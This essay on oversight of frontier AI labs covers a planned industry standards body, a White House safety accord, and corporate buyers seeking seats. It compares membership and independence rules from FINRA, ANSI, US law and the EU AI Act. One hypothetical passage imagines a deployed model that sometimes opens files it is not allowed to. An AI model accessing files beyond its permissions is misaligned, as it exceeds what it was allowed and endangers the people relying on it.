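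## Industry-wide oversight of frontier AI and the buyers who want a seat

A lab that delays a risky model may lose sales to a rival that doesn't. Rules that covered every frontier lab would reduce that pressure. In 2026, the labs, the White House and a group of large corporate buyers considered who should write them.

### The standards body the labs are planning

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's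 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) described a plan to go ahead without government oversight. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the labs first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's article, attributes the failure to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action. According to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Zuckerberg reportedly also advised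 Trump against the labs' own plan.

Nvidia sells chips to the labs and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it their partner. If this account is right, a partner helped ensure that the body would have no public supervisor before the body even existed. Huang may sincerely think regulation would do harm, but rules that slowed the training of new models could also reduce Nvidia's orders.

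The planned authority would have four main jobs:

- supporting tests of new models by third parties before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had enough resources.

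For the leading posts, the group has considered former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg and two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's centre. The group had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

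The two scientific candidates show how hard it is to find experts without ties. Christiano helps govern the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and METR might want accreditation from the body that Barnes advised. Neither is a customer, and both know a great deal about testing models. A rule that covered only shares and sales contracts would miss both ties.

Nobody had decided who could join. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though the authority could apply its standards to them once their models reached a capability threshold of its choosing. Some people in the industry fear the standards will become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers.

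The fear that large labs will write rules only they can afford to follow is a good argument for giving customers seats. A bank that buys AI models wants several suppliers to choose from, so it would have a reason to object to such a rule. The bank would be protecting its own budget, but smaller developers and other buyers would benefit too. The bank would have less reason to object to a rule that was cheap for every lab but too weak to protect people who neither build nor buy the models.

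*AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 1 October the three companies were still pressing ahead and aiming to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

### What makes FINRA more than an industry club

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to it. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. So far, the labs' plan has few of these features.

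| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | Undecided |
| Money | Fees from member firms | No announced source |
| Government supervisor | SEC | None |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |

Compulsory membership makes industry funding much less dangerous. Standard & Poor's ratings became more generous after bond issuers, who could take their business to another agency, began paying for them. A brokerage that resents a FINRA inspection can't take its fees to a more lenient regulator. A lab probably could leave a voluntary authority, and if three labs paid for most of it, a threat to leave would be serious.

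FINRA's by-laws reserve ten seats on its board for the industry, divided among small, medium and large firms and a few specialised businesses. Public governors must outnumber industry governors. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a broker, and anyone who worked for one in the past year counts as an industry governor. The board can end the term of a governor who no longer fits their category.

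These rules handle formal ties better than ties that develop gradually. A professor who joins as a public governor may spend six years among financiers, accept a seat on an investment fund's board and come to see most investor complaints as naive. A brokerage executive can retire, wait a little over a year and qualify as a member of the public. Lawyers who represent investors have complained that too many public governors come from finance. But governors with that background understand what they are regulating, and a board of complete outsiders would depend heavily on FINRA's staff.

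FINRA can also define the public more easily than an AI authority could. Its rules mostly protect brokers' customers, so a public governor with an ordinary brokerage account is among the people they protect. An AI authority would have to protect people who have never bought a model. If it copied FINRA's definition and replaced "broker" with "frontier lab", an executive from a bank that uses AI could count as public unless the bank's contract was material.

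One such seat could decide a vote. On a board with ten industry governors and eleven public ones, the labs need only one public governor to form a majority. If that governor ran a company that wanted cheaper models and fewer restrictions, the public majority would disappear on questions where labs and customers agree. The board would still look balanced, and it might work well on questions where the labs and the customer disagreed, such as prices or reliability.

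### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI) signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised to monitor its own models, have independent outsiders audit them and give a committee of its directors the job of oversight. The six also agreed to hold regular meetings on common safety standards. Huang and Zuckerberg, both opponents of regulation, played key roles in gathering support for it, according to Nolan.

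Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Companies that break their promises still face some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against companies that mislead people about safety, and the day after the companies signed the accord over lunch, it disclosed a broad safety investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic.

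The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The White House then published deadlines, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists. The third column adds what the deadlines leave undecided.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
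| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | Which "critical areas" the controls cover |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | When the full safeguards must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors, which would check compliance | What happens if the committee doesn't meet |

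The dates are specific, but they don't bind the companies. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) called them firm deadlines but noted that the accord is voluntary. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, pointed out that the White House said the companies "will aim" to carry out the measures, and that there is no clear penalty for missing a date.

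Each lab hires its own auditor. Under a similar arrangement in Gujarat, factories chose and paid their auditors, who reported far less pollution than there was. The labs' auditors may have more to lose, since a large evaluator that approved a dangerous model would attract worldwide attention. Still, a lab that can drop its auditor has some power over what the auditor writes. The planned standards authority would leave that power in place if it only accredited auditors, but it could remove much of it by assigning auditors to labs and paying them from a common fund.

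### Would a customer's executive count as independent?

The published deadlines call for an "independent board committee", but neither they nor Duball's summary of the accord's four points includes a test for who may sit on it. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that when the companies signed the accord, Zuckerberg, who chairs Meta's board, said all their boards would "independently review" the auditors' reports. "Independently" here describes how the boards will review the reports, and a board with no members from outside the company could still review them that way.

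Companies might fall back on stock exchanges' independence tests, which many customers' executives would pass. Nasdaq's rule disqualifies a director who is an executive of a firm whose payments to the company exceeded 5% of the company's annual revenue, or $200,000 if that is more, in any of the past three years. For a lab with revenue of $40 billion, the limit would be $2 billion, so the chief executive of a bank that spent $1.9 billion a year on the lab's models could still qualify as independent. The board must also find that a director has no other relationship that would interfere with independent judgement, but it makes that decision itself.

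The amount a customer pays is also a poor measure of how much it depends on the product. A bank might pay a lab $20 million a year, a tiny sum for both companies, and still run its fraud checks, call centre and software development on the lab's models. If the board committee proposed to withdraw a model, that bank's executive would have a strong reason to object.

A committee could define independence more strictly by excluding anyone whose employer uses the company's models in important operations. This would rule out a lot of capable people, because most large companies now use AI somewhere. A more practical rule might let them serve but have them recuse themselves from votes on suspending a model their employer relies on.

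The government's side of the accord also includes an AI buyer, the Pentagon. Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the task force, joined the administration as the Pentagon's technology chief, and the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic earlier in the year to accept fewer limits on Claude. The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has useful experience because he used to chair the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, is also a vice-chair, so the task force includes interests other than the military's as a customer.

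The task force began by bluntly asking the labs to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Since December, the task force has communicated with the six companies through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Faisal. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the forum, so the government's main channel to the industry is now an association of developers.

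### What the buyers want

Large companies that use AI had begun to organise by then. In August Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, was trying to unite American companies around a common approach to AI risk, according to *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026). On 19 November JPMorgan, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. A deployer, in this sense, is a company that uses someone else's model.

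The council is a lobbying coalition with no power to review a lab's decisions, but its demands suggest what large customers would put on the agenda if they sat on an oversight body. In an open letter, the council argued that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy.

The council's best argument is that labs have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use the affected models. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills (2026) in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy* that deployers are often left out even though they are "still mitigating the risk on the other side".

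Suppose a lab discovers that its model sometimes opens files it isn't allowed to. The lab informs the government and starts fixing the problem. An airline that uses the same model to schedule maintenance isn't told, so it doesn't restrict the model's access or ask an engineer to check last week's schedules. Passengers would be safer if the airline knew. A lab might keep quiet for fear of losing the contract, which is a reason to make notification a rule.

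Labs also have a legitimate reason to delay telling customers about a weakness. If thousands of customers learn of it before the lab has fixed it, one of them may leak it to someone who will exploit it. Software companies have the same problem, and often tell a few affected users first, then everyone once a fix is ready. Customers on a standards body would know which details they need immediately and which can wait, and could help the body write a similar rule for AI.

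The council's other worry could conflict with safety. Bailey said companies fear that a safety incident could lead to something like a "kill switch" that abruptly shuts down a model they have built into critical systems. He argued that a shutdown could create new risks. He has a point, because an airline that loses its scheduling system may strand passengers, and a drug company could lose track of a batch of medicine.

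But companies would also dislike shutdowns that make the public safer. Suppose a faulty model will cause $50 million of harm in the week it takes to repair, including $5 million to the businesses that use it. Shutting the model down at once would prevent the harm but cost those businesses $20 million in lost work. Society would gain a net $30 million, but the businesses would lose a net $15 million, so they would want the model to stay on.

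If each business kept a tested backup system, a shutdown might cost them only $3 million, leaving them with a net gain of $2 million, and they would probably support it. An oversight body could learn a lot from how a customer talks about shutdowns. A customer who asks for backups and advance warning is trying to make shutdowns cheaper, which also makes them easier to use. One who asks for a higher threshold before any shutdown is asking other people to bear more risk.

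Bailey's comments don't show which of these the council prefers. The council also wants to make a stronger case for AI's benefits to a sceptical public, which is normal for a business coalition but awkward for a member of a safety body. Its members have mixed interests too. United Airlines would suffer from a model that caused accidents, and JPMorgan could lose money to criminals who used AI for fraud, so some misuse by strangers would still harm these companies.

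### A government board with labs and buyers

The US Department of Homeland Security had already tried putting AI labs and corporate users on the same board. In April 2024 it announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and airports. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas chaired the board, which had 22 founding members.

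| Group | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | 10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Other large companies | 3 | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
| Civil rights groups, researchers and other experts | 6 | Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
| Public officials | 3 | Arati Prabhakar, the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle |

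The three companies in the second row mostly use other firms' technology, so they were the board's clearest corporate customers. Together with the technology companies, they held 13 of the 22 seats. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, and neither Zuckerberg nor Musk was a member. Wiley's organisation had coordinated the 2018 letter to Axon's ethics board, so at least one member had experience of challenging a company over its customers' conduct.

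The board's main product was a set of voluntary guidelines, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which the department published in November 2024. The framework divided responsibility among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. For example, developers were to test models for dangerous capabilities, and operators were to monitor how AI systems performed in use and share the results with developers.

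The corporate users thus endorsed voluntary duties for companies like their own. The framework partly overlaps with the Deployer Council's work, since it treats safety as a shared responsibility of developers and operators. The board published no voting record, so outsiders can't tell whether the buyers strengthened the guidelines, weakened them or left the drafting to the department's staff.

There was little time to test the guidelines. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this one. This required no pressure from the labs or their customers. The next administration can dissolve a board that a cabinet secretary created without a statute, however carefully the secretary balanced its members.

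### Expertise, independence and money

The strongest argument for self-regulation is that the labs understand their models better than anyone else and can change a standard in weeks. Congress is much slower. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said in September that technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Zuckerberg presented the White House accord as only "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

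Critics accept that the labs have the expertise but don't think it entitles them to the final say. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that labs should inform the rules, but that those who might benefit from weak oversight must not write them. ARI says developers have already retreated from some of their own safety commitments. The same argument would also bar customers who might benefit from weak oversight from writing the rules, although ARI's text refers to developers.

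ARI (2026) proposes that the government set binding standards on a fixed cycle and send its own examiners to check each developer. Private verifiers with government accreditation could help later, but only once there is a "robust market that can resist capture", and the government would always make the final judgement. The labs propose the reverse order, in which industry would accredit auditors from the start. ARI's plan relies on the government to hire enough experts and to protect the public even though its own departments buy AI.

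Other outsiders besides buyers are also asking for more say. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI oversight from 2026. One came from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, and the others from evaluators, policy researchers and a group made up mostly of academics and civil society organisations outside the rich countries. All four treated independent oversight as essential, and three called for shared standards. But few people had signed more than one letter, which Pielemeier saw as a sign of poor coordination. A standards body that invited "civil society" to fill one seat would have to choose among groups with quite different priorities, whereas seven large companies have already agreed on a common agenda.

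*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter about bodies that set climate-related standards for companies, offers some protection against that imbalance. It asks these bodies to publish who funds them, how much they receive and on what conditions. It also asks them to keep industry out of choosing the non-industry members, and to define each group of members precisely, because broad categories can hide how much weight commercial interests have. In an AI authority, a category called "users" could include both JPMorgan and a person denied a loan by JPMorgan's model.

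Disclosure would show where the money comes from but wouldn't make the authority less dependent on it. Public money would replace the labs' fees, but a government that disliked the authority's findings could cut its budget. Charitable money can also come from donors with a financial interest in the labs. Some of the largest donors to AI safety work have held shares in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

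American accounting offers a compromise. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that sets the rules for company accounts, used to rely partly on voluntary contributions. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress replaced these with a compulsory fee on listed companies. The companies still fund the board, but none can punish it by withholding money. A similar fee on frontier labs, and perhaps on their largest customers, could support a standards authority and cover the costs of members who have no employer to pay for their time. The fee would require an act of Congress, which neither the labs' plan nor the White House accord needs.

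## Membership rules and what each one would catch

A compulsory fee could protect a standards body's income, but the body would still need membership rules. Some rules cap the number of seats one group can hold. Others let members with a conflict of interest speak but not vote, or exclude them. The wording matters because several well-known rules are aimed at sellers, and customers can easily pass them.

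### A cap on each group's seats

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, accredits the developers of many American technical standards. Its procedures sort members of a standards committee into interest categories, such as producers, users and "general interest". For safety standards, the traditional test of balance is that "no single interest category constitutes more than one-third of the membership" (ANSI, 2025). For other standards, no category may have a majority.

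A company that buys the product counts as a user, so a 12-member committee on a safety standard could have four producers, four users and four others. A developer may, but need not, add further categories, including one for the "directly affected public", which is the closest match for third parties who are harmed.

ANSI usually classifies members by the interests of their employer or of whoever sponsors their participation. Members must disclose outside funding, which may change their category. These rules would catch a professor who attends at a lab's expense, but would probably miss a retired police chief with no sponsor, who could be classified as general interest.

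The cap is also less strict than it appears. ANSI can approve a different formula for a particular committee, and a committee that lacks balance only has to try to recruit from other groups. ANSI requires a test for dominance by one group only if someone with a direct and material interest complains in writing. Many people affected by a standard, such as a pedestrian misidentified by a camera, are unlikely to complain because they don't know the committee exists.

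### What a third of the votes can do

Suppose a safety body has 12 members and a motion needs seven votes to pass. Uncommitted members vote as if each had tossed a coin. The table shows what happens when some members are customers who have all decided to vote yes.

| Make-up of the body | Votes needed from uncommitted members | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| No customers | 7 of 12 | 39% |
| 1 customer | 6 of 11 | 50% |
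| 2 customers | 5 of 10 | 62% |
| 4 customers | 3 of 8 | 86% |
| 4 customers who may not vote | 5 of 8 | 36% |
| 4 customers and 4 members committed to no | 3 of 4 | 31% |

The first figure is below half because a tie defeats the motion. With four customers, the motion needs only three of the other eight votes. Eight coins can land in 256 ways, and 219 of those include at least three heads, which gives 86%.

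A one-third cap therefore leaves a united bloc strong, and even stronger when it opposes a motion. If four customers oppose a motion to delay a release, at least seven of the other eight members must vote for it to pass, and the chance of that is under 4%.

The last row of the table suggests an alternative to taking votes away. Four members who speak for the people a product could harm would offset the four customers, leaving the decision to the members in the middle. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a listener also learns more from opposed advisers than from advisers who lean the same way.

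A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. ANSI's example of consensus includes approval by two-thirds of those who vote, which is eight of 12. Four committed votes would raise the chance of reaching eight from 19% to 64%. Capping each group separately also doesn't stop producers and users from voting together. Four of each would have the eight votes needed to approve a standard that every other member opposed. They would still have to try to resolve the objections and explain the outcome in writing, and the objectors could appeal on procedural grounds.

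A recusal rule also needs to specify how many votes a motion requires after members withdraw. If four customers withdraw and the body still requires seven votes, seven of the remaining eight members must agree, which would block almost every motion. The 36% in the table is based on a threshold of a majority of those still voting.

The table describes a bad case, in which a disciplined bloc votes on a question that divides everyone else evenly. Real members read the same evidence and often agree, which helps explain why removing conflicted members so rarely changed an FDA committee's decision. Customers also disagree with one another, so they may not vote as a bloc.

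### A legal duty of balance

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that the US president or a federal agency sets up to give advice. The current text, in *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, calls for membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. It also calls for safeguards against inappropriate influence by the appointing official or any special interest, but it sets no numerical cap.

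A 2020 dispute tested the duty unusually clearly. That January, Attorney General William Barr set up a commission to study American policing. All 18 members were current or former law enforcement officials. The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, asked him to add civil rights leaders, public health experts and academics. The commission's leaders replied without addressing the request, and the fund sued.

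The government argued that the Act did not apply to the commission and that courts had no workable standard for judging balance, but it did not try to show that the commission was balanced. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* (2020). He thought a court could at least recognise an extreme case, and he was "hard pressed to think of a starker example" of a committee that broke the balance requirement. More than 20 outsiders had testified or taken part in meetings, but none was a member of the commission.

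The fund won the case, but its allies did not get onto the commission. Bates ordered the government either to fix the violations or to print a notice about them near the front of the commission's report, in type at least as large as the rest. Barr published the report with the notice in December 2020 (Bates, 2021, *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr*). The government later conceded that the commission's founding documents contained no safeguards against inappropriate influence. The fund also learned through a public records request that a police union lobbyist had joined the working group on "respect for law enforcement". A rule that applied only to the 18 commissioners would not have caught this.

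The duty of fair balance catches a body made up entirely of one group, but it probably wouldn't catch many bodies that are less one-sided. Axon's first ethics board, with two serving police leaders among its eight members, would almost certainly have passed. Judges also disagree about how much balance a technical committee needs. In a 1989 case about a committee on microbes in food, one appeals judge thought the work was so scientific that the committee could be fairly balanced without any consumer advocates. A lab could make the same argument about a committee that tests AI models.

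Another judge in the 1989 case, Harry Edwards, thought courts should infer members' viewpoints from their background and employment rather than from opinions they had expressed. This makes the rule easier to apply, and it would count a serving police chief as representing the police viewpoint whatever the chief believed. But it treats a chief who has spent years limiting surveillance the same as one who wants more of it.

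Balance can also refer to members' expertise. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointees to the committee that recommends vaccines for Americans. The judge found that at most six of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and concluded that the committee was probably not fairly balanced for its work.

In October, a government lawyer told an appeals court that the ruling was preventing the committee from meeting, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one of the judges said he couldn't tell what authority it was based on. The appeal could narrow what courts can do about a badly balanced committee.

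None of this law applies to a council a company sets up for itself. A lab could copy the "fairly balanced" wording into its council's charter, but an excluded group would usually have no right to sue. Standing can be difficult to establish even in a suit against the government. In 2016 cigarette makers lost a challenge to three of the 12 members of an FDA committee on menthol because they could not show that the appointments were likely enough to harm them.

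### A voice without a vote

American law gives the medical device industry a non-voting representative on each of the FDA's device panels. The FDA's drug committees have usually had a non-voting industry member too. The law on drug committees calls for someone from a company "not directly affected by the matter" under review. Under FDA regulations, these members must also show restraint and avoid "unseemly advocacy".

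These seats are for sellers, but a lab could offer customers the same terms. A hospital executive could then explain how doctors use a model and which errors they notice, without voting on its release.

In the 12-member example, the motion's 36% chance of passing when four customers may not vote assumes that they persuade nobody. If they raised each of the other eight members' chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, the motion's chance of passing would rise to 59%. This would be a good result if the customers had supplied accurate information and a bad one if they had left out the cases in which the model harmed someone else, but a rule about votes would allow both.

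In April 2025 the FDA announced that, where the law allowed, it would limit the appointment of regulated companies' employees as official committee members, even in non-voting seats. Company experts could still speak at meetings like other members of the public. An oversight body can therefore hear from people with a conflict of interest without making them members, though a visitor has fewer chances to correct a mistake during a discussion.

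### Independence from AI providers

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts and a separate body for interested groups. The panel helps the EU's AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models and can alert it to serious risks. Its members must demonstrate "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". The word "any" means the rule covers employees of a rival lab as well as those of the lab under review.

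The panel's independence test does not clearly cover customers. The Act defines a provider, roughly, as an organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The test doesn't mention deployers, the organisations that only use AI. On this wording, an employee of a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool it bought could qualify as independent.

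If a bank builds a fraud detector on a lab's model and runs it under the bank's own name, an employee of the bank might not pass the test, because the bank may have become a provider itself. The two employers could depend equally on the lab. The test would also exclude most partners, since companies that resell or host frontier models usually have AI products of their own.

The panel's members must also act impartially and publish a declaration of interests, so the hospital's employee would at least have to reveal the connection. The exclusion limits the panel's practical experience, because many of the people who have trained or tested the largest models work for providers. The panel has to rely on people who have left providers or who study the models from outside.

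Customers have a clearer place in the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The Commission has to balance its membership between "commercial and non-commercial interests". Labs and their customers both count as commercial, so if the two sides had equal numbers, an added customer would take a lab's seat rather than a civil society group's. For questions on which sellers and buyers agree, this rule works better than ANSI's separate caps.

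### How large a contract counts

Nasdaq's independence test for directors compares payments with the recipient's revenue, while the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) test compares them with the revenue of the company where the director works. If the chief executive of a customer that pays a lab $500 million a year joined the lab's board, the Nasdaq test would compare that payment with the lab's revenue of, say, $60 billion, and the NYSE test would compare it with the customer's revenue of, say, $50 billion.

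| | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that sets the limit | The other company's (here, the customer's) | The recipient's (here, the lab's) |
| General limit | 2%, or $1 million if that is more | 5%, or $200,000 if that is more |
| Limit in this case | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Payment | $500 million | $500 million |
| Result | Passes | Passes |

The customer could double its spending without exceeding either limit. The NYSE's test works better for customers because it measures the purchase against the buyer's revenue. A customer with $20 billion in revenue that paid the same $500 million would fail it, since the limit would fall to $400 million, while Nasdaq's limit would still be $3 billion.

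The two tests can also give different results for partners. If a lab paid $10 billion a year to a cloud company with $300 billion in revenue, the cloud company would be the recipient, and the limit would be $6 billion under the NYSE test and $15 billion under Nasdaq's. An executive of the cloud company would therefore fail the NYSE test but could pass Nasdaq's.

Boards must also weigh a director's other relationships, but the stock exchanges designed their independence rules to protect shareholders from directors who might defer to management. Under the NYSE's rules, owning even a large block of shares does not by itself stop a director from counting as independent, because shareholders usually want directors to care about the share price. On a safety body, the same holding could give a member a reason to oppose an expensive delay.

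Both payment tests cover only the director's current employer, so a customer's chief executive can pass days after retiring, even if the contract was their idea. A lab could add a waiting period of a few years, though a retired executive may still see things as a customer would.

### When a strict rule removes the wrong people

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred holders of the agency's research grants from its advisory committees. His stated aim was to make the committees more independent. The argument was reasonable on its face, since scientists who depend on an agency's money may hesitate to criticise it. Members of a company's advisory council may likewise hesitate to criticise the company if it pays them.

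But the EPA funds a lot of environmental research, so the ban fell mainly on university scientists. It did not apply to employees of the companies the agency regulates. In 2019 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that academics' share of the EPA's Science Advisory Board had dropped from about three-quarters to about half early in the Trump administration. The ban was probably not the only cause, because the new administration was also replacing members whose terms had ended.

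In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled against the EPA's ban on grant holders serving as advisers because the agency had not properly explained it, and later struck the ban down. An appeals court in Washington found similar faults in April. The agency had not addressed the possibility that people good enough to win its grants might be among the best qualified to advise it. Ethics rules already allowed grant holders to serve if they recused themselves from particular matters that affected their grants.

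The courts objected that the agency had not explained its ban. They did not rule that an agency could never exclude its grant holders, so a better-explained ban might have survived.

A frontier lab could, deliberately or not, adopt a membership rule that sounds strict but doesn't exclude its customers. For example, a rule against appointing anyone who had received the lab's research grants or free access to its models would remove many of the academics who study AI safety, while leaving the chief executives of its largest customers eligible. Before adopting an exclusion rule, a lab could list the people it would like to appoint and publish how many from each group the rule would remove. Readers could then see if nearly all of those removed came from universities and none from customers.

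### A set of rules for a lab

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier treat membership as one of five choices in designing an AI ethics board, along with its responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making and resources. Even a perfectly independent board can be useless if nobody has to act on its advice, so the design below assumes a body of eight voting members that reviews major releases and can delay them.

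#### A separate panel for customers

The lab would keep customers off the safety body and give them their own panel, much as the EU separates its advisory forum from its scientific panel. The safety body, not the sales department, would send questions to the customer panel and receive its answers. The safety body could ask for error logs and incident records as well as opinions.

There is a fairly strong case for listening to customers, because Axon's police members and CHAI's hospitals both supplied information about daily practice that others lacked. The case for putting customers on a separate panel is weaker, since no study has compared that with giving them seats on the advisory body itself.

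The drawback of a panel is that customers aren't in the room to interrupt when an academic misunderstands how people use the product. They answer only what the safety body thinks to ask. Inviting one or two customers to part of each meeting would partly fix this. The panel should also include small organisations, which may see different failures.

#### No customer votes on releases

Customers and partners would not vote on whether to release, delay or withdraw a model. The FDA voting data give this rule moderate support. The members closest to a sponsor tended to favour its drug, but members with conflicts of interest rarely decided the result.

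If OpenAI applied the rule to its Safety and Security Committee, Adam D'Angelo would lose his vote on releases because Quora resells OpenAI's models. Two of the three remaining voting members could then decide on a release. OpenAI would probably need to add a member, because one absence could leave the committee deadlocked.

Taking away a member's vote, as Congress did on FDA committees, should lose less expertise than taking away the seat. The rule could let customers vote where they bear most of the harm, such as on a policy for notifying customers about faults. This exception should not apply to release decisions, which usually involve harm to outsiders as well as customers.

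#### Appointment by outsiders

Outside organisations, rather than the lab, would choose the members. Three or four of them, such as a scientific academy, a civil liberties group and a public health association, could each fill two or three seats, so that none could appoint a majority. The pollution experiment in Gujarat provides the best evidence for this rule, although it also relied on repeat measurements, which have no equivalent for most ethical judgements.

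An outside appointer may have an agenda too, as the cases of Kennedy and Pruitt show. Using several appointers limits that risk, though each would need to disclose any money from the lab or its customers.

Outsiders may also find it harder to judge who understands the technology. A lab knows which researchers can read an evaluation report critically, but a civil liberties group may not know. The lab could suggest candidates and publish its objections to other candidates, but the appointers would decide. They would also need to work quickly. Before Kennedy changed the vaccine committee, filling its seats took about two years. A lab might release several generations of models in that time.

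#### Fixed terms

Each member would serve a single four-year term, with two of the eight seats changing every year. Even someone who controlled every new appointment would need three years to replace a majority. Kennedy, by contrast, announced his first new vaccine advisers two days after dismissing the old committee. The charter would allow members to be removed for misconduct but not for what they advise, as Schuett and colleagues also recommend.

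A single term removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. This is a sensible inference from incentives, but nobody appears to have tested it on safety bodies. A single term also means that members leave just when they have learned how the lab operates. A lab with few qualified candidates might prefer two-year terms that the outside appointers can renew once.

#### Control over the agenda

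The body could raise any subject, call its own meetings, hire staff and see the documents behind a release. The lab would have to tell the body about every major model before announcing it, and about any large change in how customers could use an existing one. The cases support this rule better than any of the others, because Axon's school drone and Microsoft's reported GPT-4 test both bypassed a board, and different members would not have prevented that.

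A promise to consult needs a penalty for breaking it. Axon's operating principles contained such a promise but set no penalty. A modest penalty, based on the notice in the Barr case, would require a lab that released a model without the required review to say so prominently in its announcement and technical report. A contract with the body's members could make this enforceable. The body could also have the power to suspend the release, but a lab might resist that more.

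An advisory body that chooses its own subjects needs time and technical staff. Part-time members may spend months on a vivid but unlikely danger and miss a dull fault in how the lab stores customers' data. They might also depend on the staff to understand the issues. Requests from the customer panel would help the body choose subjects, if it could decline them.

#### Publication

The body would publish its funding, its members' ties and every recusal. For each review, it would also publish the question, the recommendation, the vote and the lab's response. Researchers could measure bias on FDA committees only because they had named votes to compare with declared interests. Nobody can make that comparison for Axon's current council or for the directors who review releases at OpenAI.

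Publication helps outsiders detect influence, but the mixed results of the disclosure experiments suggest it may not make members less biased. It may also make experts less frank, as the former Medicare official Sean Tunis recalled.

Some details could also help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. The body could publish the result and its reasons at once, and a year later publish how each member voted, withholding only what would still be dangerous. The body should decide what to withhold after hearing the lab's objections, because a lab with that power could also hide an embarrassing disagreement.
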